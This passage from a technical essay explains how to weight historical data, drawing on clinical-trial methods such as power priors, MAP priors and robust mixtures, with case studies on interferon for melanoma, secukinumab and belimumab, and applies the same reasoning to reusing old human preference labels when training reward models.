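| The same organization ran the study, with largely the same investigators | The same labelling company and largely the same annotators did the work | In payment records, but often missing from shared data |
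| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | No change in the product, annotators' pay or public events would alter the choices | Rarely in one place |

Public datasets vary widely in how much they record about each comparison. Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness gives little more than the text of two conversations and which one the annotator preferred. A developer who reuses it can't check who judged a pair or which model wrote each response. OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of summaries also include a code for the annotator, the batch, and the policy that produced each summary. Saving this information at the time takes almost no effort, but nobody can reconstruct it reliably years later.

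The Duke comparison would have failed several of Pocock's conditions. Two of the three earlier trials used different drug combinations, the trials stretched back over 17 years, and none matched the Duke study's radiotherapy. The 1993 paper reported all of this, so a reader with Pocock's list could have spotted the problem six years before the randomized results.

Patient characteristics can matter more than people expect. Dron, Golchi and colleagues (2019), in *Minimizing control group allocation in randomized trials using dynamic borrowing*, searched a public archive for large trials in previously treated patients with the most common type of lung cancer and found four. Median survival in the control groups was 8, 8, 10 and 25 months. The 25-month trial had admitted only patients with less advanced cancer and had given them radiotherapy alongside chemotherapy. Human feedback grouped under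 a label such as "helpfulness comparisons" could differ just as much, for example between one-line factual questions and long conversations about a user's marriage.

The final condition is the hardest to check because it covers whatever the others missed. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) objects that researchers who use historical controls almost assume they already know everything that determines how patients respond. Statistical adjustment failed in the trials that Sacks and colleagues collected, which supports this objection. Researchers can also use Pocock's list only to decide whether to include a dataset. To decide how much each past patient in it should count, they need a formal method of discounting.

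### When past patients are good enough

Some arguments for historical controls are good, and the best concerns very large effects. Peto and Pike accept in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* that past patients may be enough when a new treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. If survival rises from 5% to 90%, no plausible difference between the patients could explain the increase.

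Rare diseases are a more difficult case. Altman, a medical statistician writing in the *BMJ*, allows historical controls only in tightly controlled situations where the condition is relatively rare. The usual argument is that such diseases have too few patients for a randomized trial. That explains why researchers need the old data, but the comparison can still be badly biased.

Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, tested the argument on childhood cancers. Although these cancers are rare, the team found 48 randomized comparisons with the figures they needed. Before a trial starts, its planners estimate how the control group will do, usually from past results. Moroz and colleagues used that estimate as a stand-in for a historical control group and compared it with how the control group actually did.

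Control patients did better than planners had estimated in 34 of 47 cases, and the average difference across all 47 was 3.8 percentage points. The median new treatment beat its actual controls by 2.0 points and the planners' estimate by 6.5, so a historical comparison would have made it look about three times as good. Planners can be deliberately cautious, so their estimates are not quite the same as historical control groups, but the direction of the difference matches what Sacks and colleagues found in adults.

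Researchers can't fix this by adding 3.8 points to every historical control group, because the individual errors ranged from 23 points too high to 34 points too low. An 85-point improvement would be larger than the largest of these errors, but the 20- to 34-point difference between the Duke patients and past patients would not.

A third defence is stable outcomes: if a disease has run the same course for decades despite changes in care, last decade's patients are a reasonable guide to this decade's. Evidence of stability has to come from several past control groups, because one group cannot show how much results vary between studies. Moroz and colleagues found that planners underestimated how well control groups would do by a wider margin in cancers with a better outlook. That fits the idea that a uniformly bad outcome leaves less room for change, though they had no explanation for the pattern.

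Preference data have rough equivalents. A developer may find only a handful of people who can judge medical answers in Welsh, so old labels are valuable, though not necessarily accurate. If 98% of annotators once preferred a fluent answer over gibberish, the developer doesn't need to repeat the comparison. And when people compare answers to a multiplication problem, they should keep preferring the correct one as long as they care about the result.

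Peto and Pike also recommend using past patients to check a randomized trial. If a new treatment wins, but the randomized controls did much worse than similar patients in earlier studies, the result is probably a fluke. A developer could run the same kind of check with a small batch of new labels. Suppose one model beat another in 70% of 10,000 old comparisons, but each now wins half of 200 new ones. The standard error with 200 labels is only about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point drop, and the annotators, the prompts or the guide have probably changed.

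## Interferon for melanoma: raising old data to a power

The power prior is a popular way to give past patients less weight than new ones. It counts each past patient as the same fraction of a new one, so at a weight of 0.5, two past patients count as one new patient. The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen set out the method in 2000. They later used it to combine two melanoma trials that had nearly the same design but different results.

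### Two trials of the same treatment

Melanoma is a skin cancer that often comes back after surgery. Between 1984 and 1990, the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group (ECOG), an American network of cancer researchers, enrolled 286 high-risk patients in a trial called E1684. After surgery, patients received a year of high-dose interferon, a drug that stimulates the immune system, or observation alone. *Interferon alfa-2b adjuvant therapy of high-risk resected cutaneous melanoma* (Kirkwood, Strawderman and colleagues, 1996) reported median survival of 3.8 years with interferon and 2.8 years without it. American and European regulators approved the treatment in 1996 based on E1684, according to Ives (2017).

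ECOG ran a second trial, E1690, from 1991 to 1995 to confirm the result and to try a lower, less toxic dose. This time, patients on high-dose interferon lived no longer than those under observation. An editorial based on the early results concluded that doctors should not treat the high dose as standard. Kirkwood (2000) replied in *Adjuvant interferon in the treatment of melanoma* that the editorial relied on very incomplete information.

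E1690 had 642 patients in three arms, 427 of them in the two arms that matched the earlier trial, E1684. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* (Ibrahim, Chen and Chu, 2012) compares those two arms with E1684. In the table, a hazard ratio of 1.32 means observation patients died at 1.32 times the rate of interferon patients. The cure rates come from a model that assumes some patients are cured, and the estimates depend on where the survival curve flattens out. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

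| | E1684 | E1690 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio for death | 1.32 (0.98–1.78) | 1.00 (0.75–1.33) |
| Hazard ratio for relapse or death | 1.43 (1.08–1.89) | 1.28 (1.00–1.65) |
| Cure rate for survival, observation | 25% (12–41%) | 49% (36–60%) |
| Cure rate for survival, interferon | 40% (32–49%) | 47% (37–56%) |

Interferon patients did slightly better in the second trial than in the first, but the cure rate for observation patients nearly doubled. Later control patients had also done better than earlier ones in the breast cancer studies, where the researchers had used different drugs and entry rules. The melanoma trials had far fewer such differences. The same organization ran both, one straight after the other, in the same patient population and with the same high-dose treatment. Age, tumour depth and other known risk factors also matched closely.

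Ibrahim and colleagues found no statistically significant time trend or differences between hospitals. They suggest that E1690's observation patients may have received other treatments after relapsing, which the survival analysis did not account for. Old data can therefore pass almost every check on Pocock's list and still give a poor estimate of how today's control patients will do.

Ibrahim and colleagues nonetheless considered the trials compatible enough to combine. ECOG had designed E1690 to confirm E1684, and separate analyses had left doctors arguing about which trial to believe. The team also pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, but overlap is a weak test. By a rough calculation from the table, the two hazard ratios for death are 1.3 standard errors apart, which could easily be chance. The cure rates in the two observation arms also have overlapping intervals, yet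 they are about 2.5 standard errors apart.

### How the power prior works

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity θ is before the new data arrive. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the data at each value of θ, to get an updated distribution called the posterior. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, added the old data to this calculation with their likelihood raised to a power a0:

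posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ | new data) × L(θ | old data)^a0 × π₀(θ)

Here π₀ is the initial prior, which describes what was plausible before either dataset. If a0 is 0, the old likelihood becomes 1 everywhere, so the old data have no effect. If a0 is 1, the analysis gives old and new observations equal weight. Bennett and colleagues show that with yes-or-no outcomes, a fixed a0 multiplies the old counts. At a0 = 0.5, 60 wins in 100 old comparisons have the same effect as 30 wins in 50.

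Discounting doesn't correct the old data. Thirty wins in 50 is still a 60% win rate, so if the true rate is now 50%, the old data still pull the estimate too high, though less than they would at full weight.

Ibrahim and colleagues treated E1684 as the old data and E1690 as the new. They borrowed data from both the treatment and control arms of E1684. The table gives the resulting hazard ratios, with 95% intervals from the posterior distribution.

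| Weight on E1684 | Death | Relapse or death | Cure rate for survival, observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 = 0 | 1.01 (0.74–1.30) | 1.29 (0.98–1.63) | 50% |
| a0 = 0.4 | 1.08 (0.82–1.34) | 1.32 (1.04–1.62) | 44% |
| a0 = 1 | 1.14 (0.91–1.38) | 1.34 (1.10–1.60) | 39% |

The survival result is inconclusive at every weight, since each interval includes 1, which would mean no benefit. The relapse result depends on the weight. With E1690 alone, the interval includes 1, but it excludes 1 once E1684's 286 patients are counted as about 114.

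The team preferred a0 = 0.4 because two standard measures of model fit were best there, and removing a few influential patients didn't change this. However, they chose the weight after seeing that the trials disagreed. They acknowledged that it would have been better to specify the analysis in E1690's protocol before collecting any data. If the analysis isn't specified in advance, researchers can try several weights and report the one that gives the answer they want.

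The old trial's result also weakened with longer follow-up. At about seven years, E1684's survival benefit had a one-sided p-value of 0.024. After a median follow-up of 12.6 years, the p-value was 0.09 and the benefit was no longer statistically significant, according to Wilson (2006), *Letter from Dr. Kenneth Wilson*. A developer can have a similar problem if annotators later correct some of the old labels, and the remedy is to use the corrected labels before deciding how much weight to give the old data.

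### The same weight in a training loss

Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior turns the multiplication into addition:

−log posterior = loss on new data + a0 × loss on old data − log π₀(θ) + constant

A reward model's loss is also a negative log-likelihood, so using a fixed a0 is mathematically identical to multiplying the loss on every old comparison by a0. The same is true for DPO, whose loss is a negative log-likelihood with scores computed from the policy. The initial prior corresponds to any penalty on the model's parameters during training.

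Developers already choose a value of a0, even if they don't call it that. Llama 3's developers in effect gave earlier batches a weight of 1 in the reward model and 0 in DPO. A method called NS-DPO gives a comparison less weight as it ages.

The identity is limited because a Bayesian analysis produces a whole distribution, which shows how uncertain θ is, while ordinary training searches only for the distribution's highest point. The scores from a reward model trained on heavily discounted data therefore don't show how little evidence supports them.

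Developers can also set a0 by accident. Suppose a developer has 10,000 old comparisons and 500 new ones, and draws half of every training batch from each set. Each new comparison then appears 20 times as often as each old one, so a0 is 0.05.

### The best weight for a known drift

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a single number, such as how often people now prefer the shorter of two correct answers. The developer has n new observations and n0 old ones, each with variance s². The old ones were collected when the true rate differed by d, the drift. With a flat initial prior, the power prior's estimate is a weighted average of all the observations, where each new one has weight 1 and each old one has weight a0.

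The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, which equals its variance plus the square of its bias:

- average of the new data: s²/n
- average of the old data: s²/n0 + d²

The two averages have independent errors and the new one is unbiased, so the most accurate combination weights each average by 1 divided by its mean squared error. On that scale a single fresh observation has a weight of 1/s². The old data as a whole are therefore worth this many fresh observations, their effective sample size:

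s² / (s²/n0 + d²) = n0 / (1 + n0d²/s²)

Dividing by n0 gives the best weight for each old observation:

a0 = 1 / (1 + n0d²/s²)

At this weight, the combined estimate has a mean squared error of s²/(n + a0n0), the same as if the developer had collected a0n0 more new observations. The weight doesn't depend on the number of new observations.

As n0 grows, the effective sample size approaches s²/d² but never exceeds it. For a win rate near 50%, s² is 0.25, which gives the values below.

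| Drift in win rate | Worth of 1,000 old comparisons | 10,000 | 100,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 714 | 2,000 | 2,439 | 2,500 |
| 2 points | 385 | 588 | 621 | 625 |
| 5 points | 91 | 99 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 10 points | 24 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the win rate in the old comparisons is off by five points, 100,000 of them are worth no more than 100 fresh labels, and the last 90,000 add less than one label's worth. Halving that error quadruples the limit, so finding the old comparisons that best match current conditions can help more than gathering more of them.

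In the earlier example of 500 new comparisons and 10,000 old ones with a drift of ten points, the old data are as informative as 25 new comparisons. Using them at the best weight would reduce the typical error only from 2.24 points to 2.18.

A low ceiling doesn't always make it wrong to count old data in full. From the same formulas, full pooling beats ignoring the old data whenever the drift is smaller than

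√(s²/n + s²/n0)

which is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. With 500 new and 100,000 old comparisons, that is 2.2 points. If the drift is two points, pooling still helps slightly, but a conventional significance test would detect a drift of that size only about one time in seven. The developer can't rely on such a test to show when pooling starts to do harm.

Simulated trials show a similar trade-off. Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects*, simulated six cases in which researchers borrow an estimated treatment effect, such as using results from adults in a trial in children. Borrowing reduced the mean squared error when the two effects matched, and the gain shrank as the difference between them grew. A power prior with a fixed weight performed well on this measure compared with methods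 that adapt to the data. Methods that first test for a difference and then either pool or discard the old data often did badly.

A developer who doesn't know d can estimate its typical size from earlier batches. If the win rate moved by 1, 2 and 3 points between them, the average squared drift is about 4.7 and the limit is roughly 540 fresh labels. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, use a related idea to suggest a guide value for a0. In a hierarchical model, each study has its own true value, scattered around a common average. The more these values vary between studies, the less weight old data gets.

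### Why a reward model has no single drift

A reward model scores many kinds of responses, and people's judgements can change for some of them but not others. Suppose half of 100,000 old comparisons are about arithmetic, where nothing has changed, and half are about length, where the win rate has moved by ten points. Considered separately, the arithmetic comparisons should have a weight of 1 and the length comparisons about 0.0005. A developer who knew only that the average drift was five points would give all of them a weight of 0.001, so the 50,000 arithmetic comparisons would count as only 50.

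Drifts can also cancel out. If people have come to prefer shorter answers to casual questions and longer answers to technical ones, the overall win rate for short answers may not change. The formula would then set a0 to 1, and the reward model would be wrong about both kinds of question.

Mean squared error is also a poor measure of the damage because it treats every error in the same way. Through overoptimization, a bias that affects few responses at first can affect many by the end of training.

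The formula doesn't account for response shift. Judgements haven't changed, so d is zero and the old comparisons keep their full weight, but 100,000 of them will still be worth less than 100,000 new labels.

One partial remedy is to divide the old data into groups with separate weights. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2022) suggests this for records collected over a long period. It also describes a version that borrows only the parameters two studies share. In the melanoma trials, this could mean borrowing the hazard ratio but not the observation arm's survival rate.

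Ibrahim and Chen had already allowed a separate weight for each past study in an analysis of whether a disinfectant causes liver tumours in mice. The new experiment alone showed no significant effect (p = 0.28). Adding control animals from 70 earlier studies at full weight lowered the p-value to 0.04. The old and new controls had similar tumour rates overall, 25% and 26%. But the number of tumours in a single past study ranged from 1 to 54, in groups of 43 to 79 animals, and such wide variation makes full weight hard to defend.

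### Estimating the weight from the data

The obvious way to avoid guessing a0 is to treat it as another unknown. Ibrahim and Chen proposed this in the same paper. They gave a0 its own prior, usually a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, and multiplied everything together in what they called a joint power prior:

π(θ, a0) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a0 × π₀(θ) × π(a0)

The estimated weights were very low. In one example, 823 patients from one AIDS trial served as old data for another trial with 183. The weight a0 had a prior average of 0.5 and a posterior average of 0.02. In a melanoma example, E1684 was the new trial, and E1673, an older trial with 650 patients, supplied the old data. With a prior average of 0.5, the posterior average was 0.064. Even with a prior average of 0.995, which strongly favours full pooling, the posterior average was 0.142.

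Some of this drop could reflect real differences between the trials, but the formula also had a flaw. Multiplying a likelihood by a positive constant k normally doesn't change the result. But the formula raises the likelihood to the power a0, so the constant becomes k^a0. Because this factor varies with a0, it changes the relative support for different values of a0.

In an invented example, annotators preferred the shorter answer in 6 of 10 old comparisons and 6 of 10 new ones. If the shorter answer wins with probability p, the probability of the old results in the order they occurred is p⁶(1 − p)⁴. The probability of six wins in any order is 210 times as large, because there are 210 possible orders. Both are correct likelihoods. The table shows how strongly the data support full borrowing over none under each likelihood, starting from uniform priors.

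| Method | Likelihood of the results in order | Likelihood of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Joint power prior | 1,145 to 1 against borrowing | 5.5 to 1 against borrowing |
| Normalized power prior | 2 to 1 in favour | 2 to 1 in favour |

With the joint power prior, the strength of the result depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. Both versions also favour ignoring old data that agree perfectly with the new.

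Duan (2005), in *A Modified Bayesian Power Prior Approach with Applications in Water Quality Evaluation*, ran into both problems. Monitoring stations may take only four measurements a year, so regulators also want to use earlier years' records. Under the joint power prior, a0 was usually close to 0 however well the old and new measurements agreed. Branson, Spiegelhalter and Neuenschwander (2009), in *A note on the power prior*, also concluded that the standard way of estimating a0 was inappropriate. Ibrahim later co-wrote *On the normalized power prior* (2020), which studies the corrected form.

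The correction divides by the constant that the joint power prior leaves out:

π(θ, a0) = π(a0) × L(θ | old data)^a0 × π₀(θ) / c(a0), where c(a0) = ∫ L(θ | old data)^a0 × π₀(θ) dθ

Any factor k^a0 now appears in both the numerator and c(a0), so it cancels. Dividing by c(a0) also leaves the prior on a0 unchanged until new data arrive. Ye and colleagues point out that the joint power prior, by contrast, changes the distribution of a0 as soon as the old data are in, before there are any new data to compare them with.

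A developer who made a0 a trainable parameter would repeat the original mistake. Every old comparison adds a positive loss, so the optimizer can always reduce the total loss by lowering a0, and it would push a0 to zero however good the old labels were.

The correction is hard to use in a reward model because c(a0) is an integral over all of the model's parameters, which nobody could compute exactly for a network with billions of them. Even for a model of patients' repeated measurements over time, Qi, Rizopoulos and colleagues had to approximate it by simulation at a grid of weights and interpolate between them (*Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, 2022).

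A more practical method is to train several reward models with different fixed weights and compare them on fresh labels held out from training. The test doesn't include the old loss, so a low a0 has no automatic advantage. The comparison needs a fair number of labels. If two reward models rank 100 of 1,000 test pairs differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about one percentage point.

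### Old data that agree perfectly

A weakness of the normalized power prior is that it discounts old data even when the old and new estimates are identical. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, found that if the weight a0 has a Beta(p, q) prior, its posterior can then move no further towards full pooling than about Beta(p + ½, q), even with unlimited data. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, the average weight rises from 0.5 to at most 0.6.

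Their example used two trials of drugs for a bowel infection. The ratio between the drugs' results was 1.17 in the first trial and 1.16 in the second, but the posterior for a0 still hardly differed from the uniform prior.

Disagreement has a larger effect, but also a slow one. When the new study is so large that its error is negligible and the old estimate is three standard errors away, Pawel and colleagues found that the posterior for a0 has only a slight peak, at around 0.1. This matches the weight of 0.1 from the best-weight formula, but much higher weights remain plausible.

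According to *ANPP* (2024), a paper on borrowing from several past studies, a0 approaches zero as both datasets grow if they disagree by any fixed amount. This caution is reasonable because the best weight also approaches zero. The old data can never be worth more than s²/d² new observations, so each old observation has to count for less as their number rises.

Researchers disagree about whether to estimate a0. Qi and colleagues favour estimating it, because it is unclear how to set the right weight before knowing how well the datasets agree. Brard, Hampson and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, chose fixed weights for a planned trial of about 105 patients with a rare bone cancer. Fixed weights are easier to explain to doctors and don't react to chance differences, which in such a small trial may be impossible to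 tell apart from real ones.

Brard and colleagues seem to have the better argument when there is only one old dataset. Pawel and colleagues explain that how well researchers can estimate variation between studies depends on the number of studies, not the number of patients in each. One old trial and one new trial provide a single difference, and adding patients would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. A developer with one old batch of feedback and one new batch has the same problem. With several past studies, researchers can estimate how much results usually vary and build that variation into the prior, as they do with the meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior.

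## Secukinumab and belimumab: priors that give way when data disagree

The MAP prior uses several past trials to predict the control group of the next one. Later methods add dynamic borrowing, which automatically gives old data less weight when the new data disagree with the old. For example, a small trial of secukinumab borrowed data from past placebo patients, and a small trial of belimumab in children borrowed data on the drug's effect in adults.

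### A trial with six placebo patients

Ankylosing spondylitis is an inflammatory disease that gradually stiffens the spine. In *Anti-interleukin-17A monoclonal antibody secukinumab in treatment of ankylosing spondylitis*, Baeten, Baraliakos and colleagues (2013) tested secukinumab, an antibody from Novartis, on 30 patients at eight European centres. They randomly assigned 24 patients to secukinumab and only six to placebo. The main outcome was how many patients met a standard definition of 20% improvement after six weeks.

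Six patients are too few to estimate a response rate precisely. If the true placebo rate is 25%, a group of six will have no responders 18% of the time and three or more 17% of the time. The team therefore added data from the placebo groups of eight earlier trials, discounted to the equivalent of 43 patients. Their prior for the placebo rate was a Beta(11, 32) distribution, which is equivalent to observing 11 responders and 32 non-responders. They used no earlier data for the secukinumab group.

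The team excluded one secukinumab patient for a dosing error. Of the remaining 23, 14 responded, compared with one of six patients on placebo. Adding the prior to the placebo data gives an estimated response rate of (11 + 1) / (43 + 6), or 24.5%, compared with 59.2% for secukinumab. The probability that secukinumab was better was 99.8%, above the 95% threshold for success that the team had set in advance.

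The data from the old patients strengthened the result but probably didn't decide it. With a flat prior for the placebo rate, the same calculation gives about 96%, which would still have passed.

The new placebo group also provided less evidence than its size suggests. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* points out that only three of the six patients reached the six-week assessment. Baeten and colleagues counted the other three as non-responders.

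### How to build a MAP prior

Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, list the eight old placebo groups. Response rates ranged from 12% (9 of 78 patients) to 37% (19 of 51). The groups add up to 513 patients, although Baeten and colleagues give 533. The team turns them into a prediction in five steps:

1. Each trial has its own true placebo rate, π. The number of responders follows a binomial distribution with that rate.
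2. Convert each rate to log-odds, θ = log[π / (1 − π)], which can take any value.
3. Assume that the θ of every trial, including the new one, comes from a single normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ.
4. Give μ and τ their own priors, and update both with the eight old results.
5. For each plausible pair of μ and τ, draw a θ for the new trial. Converted back to percentages, these draws form the MAP prior.

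The resulting MAP prior has a mean of 26% and a 95% interval of 11% to 46%. Pooling the 513 patients would have given a 95% interval of about 21% to 29%, which describes the average of the old trials. The MAP prior is wider because it describes one new trial, which may differ from that average.

The spread between trials, τ, determines most of that width. If τ is known and the k old trials are all very large, the variance of the prediction is

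τ² + τ²/k

The first term is the new trial's departure from the average, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about the average. Adding old trials reduces only the second term, and making them larger reduces neither.

The effective sample size is roughly 1 / [π(1 − π) × variance], because each new patient adds about π(1 − π) to the information about θ. The table gives this size for the eight trials at several values of τ, taking the average placebo rate as 25%.

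| Spread between trials, τ | Range of true rates in 95% of trials | Worth of the 513 old patients | Limit with unlimited old trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% only | 513 | None |
| 0.1 | 22–29% | 242 | 533 |
| 0.25 | 17–35% | 65 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 11–47% | 18 | 21 |
| 1 | 4–70% | 5 | 5 |

The limit is inversely proportional to the square of τ, just as the value of old comparisons with a known drift is to the square of that drift. The 43 patients in the secukinumab prior correspond to a τ of about 0.3.

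The effective sample size also depends on how statisticians define it. For close approximations to the same MAP prior, Neuenschwander and colleagues got 26 patients by one method, 57 or 91 by another, and 36 to 38 by their own. They argue that adding 100 patients to a trial should raise the expected effective sample size by exactly 100. Of the methods they compared, only theirs met this requirement. A trial team that relied on the figure of 91 could recruit far too few placebo patients.

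### Why one old trial is not enough

A single old trial provides no information about τ, which measures how much trials vary, because nobody can tell from one result how far it is from the overall average. The estimate of τ therefore comes entirely from its prior.

Neuenschwander and colleagues use a half-normal prior for τ, with a median of about 0.67. If τ equals that median, one very large old trial with a 25% response rate would be worth about six new patients. If the statistician instead chose a prior a quarter as wide, the same trial would be worth about 94.

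A second trial adds little information about τ. Even if both trials had measured their placebo rates perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With eight perfectly measured trials, it would run from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate. Neuenschwander and colleagues warn against the popular uniform prior with a large upper limit, because it makes extreme values of τ so plausible that the old data have almost no influence.

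A MAP prior works unchanged on win rates, since a win rate is a proportion like a response rate. A developer would treat each past labelling batch as a trial. If the true win rate varies between batches with a standard deviation of three points, eight past batches, however large, are worth at most about 250 new labels.

The batches would also have to be exchangeable, meaning that the developer has no reason to expect any one batch to differ from the others in a particular direction. This assumption is doubtful when a model improves steadily or users come to expect more. The calculation ignores the order of the batches, so it gives last month's batch no more weight than one from two years ago. It has the same weakness in medicine, where control patients have often done better over time.

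### Adding a vague component

The Beta(11, 32) prior counts as 43 patients whatever happens in the new trial. If five of the six placebo patients had responded, the estimated placebo rate would have been only (11 + 5) / (43 + 6), or 33%, and the calculated probability that secukinumab was better would have been over 98%. The trial would have counted as a success even though 83% of the placebo patients and only 61% of the secukinumab patients had responded.

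In 2014 Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed the robust MAP prior, which mixes the MAP prior with a vague one. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, give the rule for updating the weight γ on the MAP part:

new γ = γ × Z_MAP / [γ × Z_MAP + (1 − γ) × Z_vague]

Each Z is the probability that one component gave to the new results before anyone saw them. The component that predicted the results better gains weight.

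The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let γ start at 80%, and let the vague component be flat, so that every placebo rate is equally plausible. The flat component gives each of the seven possible results, from no responders to six, a probability of 1/7, or 14.3%. The Beta(11, 32) component gives one responder a probability of 33.8% and five responders 0.78%. The new weights are:

- one responder: (0.8 × 0.338) / (0.8 × 0.338 + 0.2 × 0.143) = 90%
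- five responders: (0.8 × 0.0078) / (0.8 × 0.0078 + 0.2 × 0.143) = 18%

The table shows how this would change the conclusion of the trial, with three responders as an intermediate case.

| Placebo patients who respond | Final weight on old trials | Probability that secukinumab is better, Beta(11, 32) alone | With the robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 (actual result) | 90% | 99.8% | Over 99% |
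| 3 of 6 | 80% | Over 99% | 93% |
| 5 of 6 | 18% | Over 98% | 33% |

The mixture loses almost nothing when old and new patients respond similarly, and it prevents an absurd conclusion when their responses clearly differ. But in the middle row, the observed placebo rate has doubled to 50% and the weight on the old trials hasn't changed, because three responders were about equally likely under both components.

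Someone still has to choose the starting weight. After five responders, a starting weight of 90% would fall to 33%, and one of 50% would fall to 5%. The shape of the vague component also matters, and *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) studies how the two choices interact.

A vaguer component isn't always safer. A Beta(0.01, 0.01) distribution carries almost no information, but it puts nearly all its probability close to 0% and 100%. It therefore gives five responders in six patients a probability of only 0.59%, which is lower than the probability based on the old trials. The weight on the old trials would then rise from 80% to 84%, even though the result plainly contradicts them.

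Robust mixtures can also limit borrowing between groups within one study. Neuenschwander and colleagues reanalysed a trial of the cancer drug imatinib in 179 patients with ten types of sarcoma. Only two patients had rhabdomyosarcoma, but borrowing from the other nine types gave that group an effective sample size of 54. Putting half the weight on a component that borrowed nothing reduced this to 18. A developer with two labels from one group of users and 177 from nine others would also have to choose how much to borrow, and could hardly tell from the two labels which amount was right.

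### Other ways to adjust the weight

**Commensurate priors** centre the new control rate on the old one and estimate how closely the two agree. Jesse, Uschner and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data*, describe the version for one old source, where the new parameter follows a normal distribution centred on the old one. When the precision of that distribution (one divided by its variance) is near zero, the old data have no influence, and when it is very large, the analysis pools the two datasets. The precision needs its own prior, and with a single old source the result depends heavily on that prior. Wang, Poulin-Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating hybrid controls methodology in early-phase oncology trials*, simulated a small bladder cancer trial with two old sources. Of the commensurate priors they tried,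 they preferred one that tends to borrow less, especially when the three trials differed. Fauvel and colleagues found that commensurate priors best balanced accuracy and protection against conflict, provided that the prior on the precision was well chosen.

**The self-adapting mixture prior** sets the starting weight from the new data. The team states the smallest difference in the control rate that would matter to doctors, then compares how likely the new results are if the rate hasn't changed with how likely they are if it has moved by that amount. In an invented version of the secukinumab trial, the old placebo rate is 25% and the smallest important difference is 20 percentage points. The starting weight would be 61% if one of six placebo patients responded, 30% if three did and 7% if five did. This makes the method more sensitive to a moderate conflict than a fixed starting weight of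 80%. But the team can't write down the prior before the trial because it depends on the results, which is partly why Chen, Santos and colleagues leave it out of their comparisons.

All these methods discount every patient in an old trial equally. A newer method, the latent exchangeability prior, treats the old patients as a mixture of groups, only one of which resembles the new patients. This seems to suit preference data better, because only some kinds of judgement may have changed. But Chen, Santos and colleagues cite a simulation in which the benefit disappeared as irrelevant old patients were added to a fixed number of relevant ones.

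None of these priors transfers easily to a whole reward model. Chen, Santos and colleagues note that approximating a MAP prior by a mixture becomes fragile when there are many parameters. The rule for updating the weight is easier to adapt, because it requires only the probability that each of two models assigned to the new labels.

Suppose a reward model trained on old data always gives its preferred response a 60% chance of winning, and the alternative is a model that learns from scratch and so starts close to guessing. If both begin with equal weight and the old model is right on 60 of 100 fresh labels, its weight rises to 88%. Its weight stays at 50% if it is right on 55, and falls to 12% if it is right on 50. This is an analogy, not a full robust MAP analysis, but a developer could run it in minutes.

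### Belimumab for children with lupus

Lupus is a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Belimumab is an antibody that reduces the survival of some of the immune cells responsible. In 2011 the FDA approved it for adults and required the manufacturer to run a trial in children, in whom lupus is much rarer.

The manufacturer planned to recruit 100 children aged 5 to 17 but enrolled 93, even after relaxing the entry rules. According to *Safety and efficacy of intravenous belimumab in children with systemic lupus erythematosus*, it chose the target for practical reasons, because a trial large enough for a conventional significance test was not feasible. FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a case study for drug developers, gives the results alongside those of the two adult trials.

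| Trial | Response on placebo | Response on belimumab | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first trial | 34% | 43% | 1.5 (1.1–2.1) |
| Adults, second trial | 44% | 58% | 1.8 (1.3–2.6) |
| Children | 44% | 53% | 1.5 (0.6–3.5) |

The estimated benefit in children was similar to that in adults, but its interval was wide enough to include considerable harm. The manufacturer combined the three trials at the FDA's request, after the children's results were known.

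This analysis borrowed the difference between two randomized groups, whereas the secukinumab trial had borrowed a placebo rate. Borrowing the difference is safer in one respect, because the odds ratio stays the same if better general care raises the odds of response by the same factor in both groups.

The FDA also had other reasons to expect similar effects. The three trials measured the same outcome, the disease takes a similar course in children and adults, and the dose produced similar levels of the drug in the blood.

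### How much trust did the conclusion need?

The analysis used a robust mixture that combined the treatment effect in adults with a sceptical prior, which was centred on no effect and carried only as much information as data from a few patients. *Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children* (Pottackal, Travis and colleagues, 2019) describes the weight on the adult component as the degree of belief that the effects in children and adults are similar.

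The FDA's statisticians ran a tipping-point analysis, which repeats the calculation for every weight from 0 to 100% and finds the lowest one that supports the conclusion. Experts then decide whether that weight is reasonable. The probability that belimumab works in children reached 97.5% at a weight of 55%. FDA reviewers judged a weight of at least 55% reasonable, and the agency approved the drug for children in April 2019.

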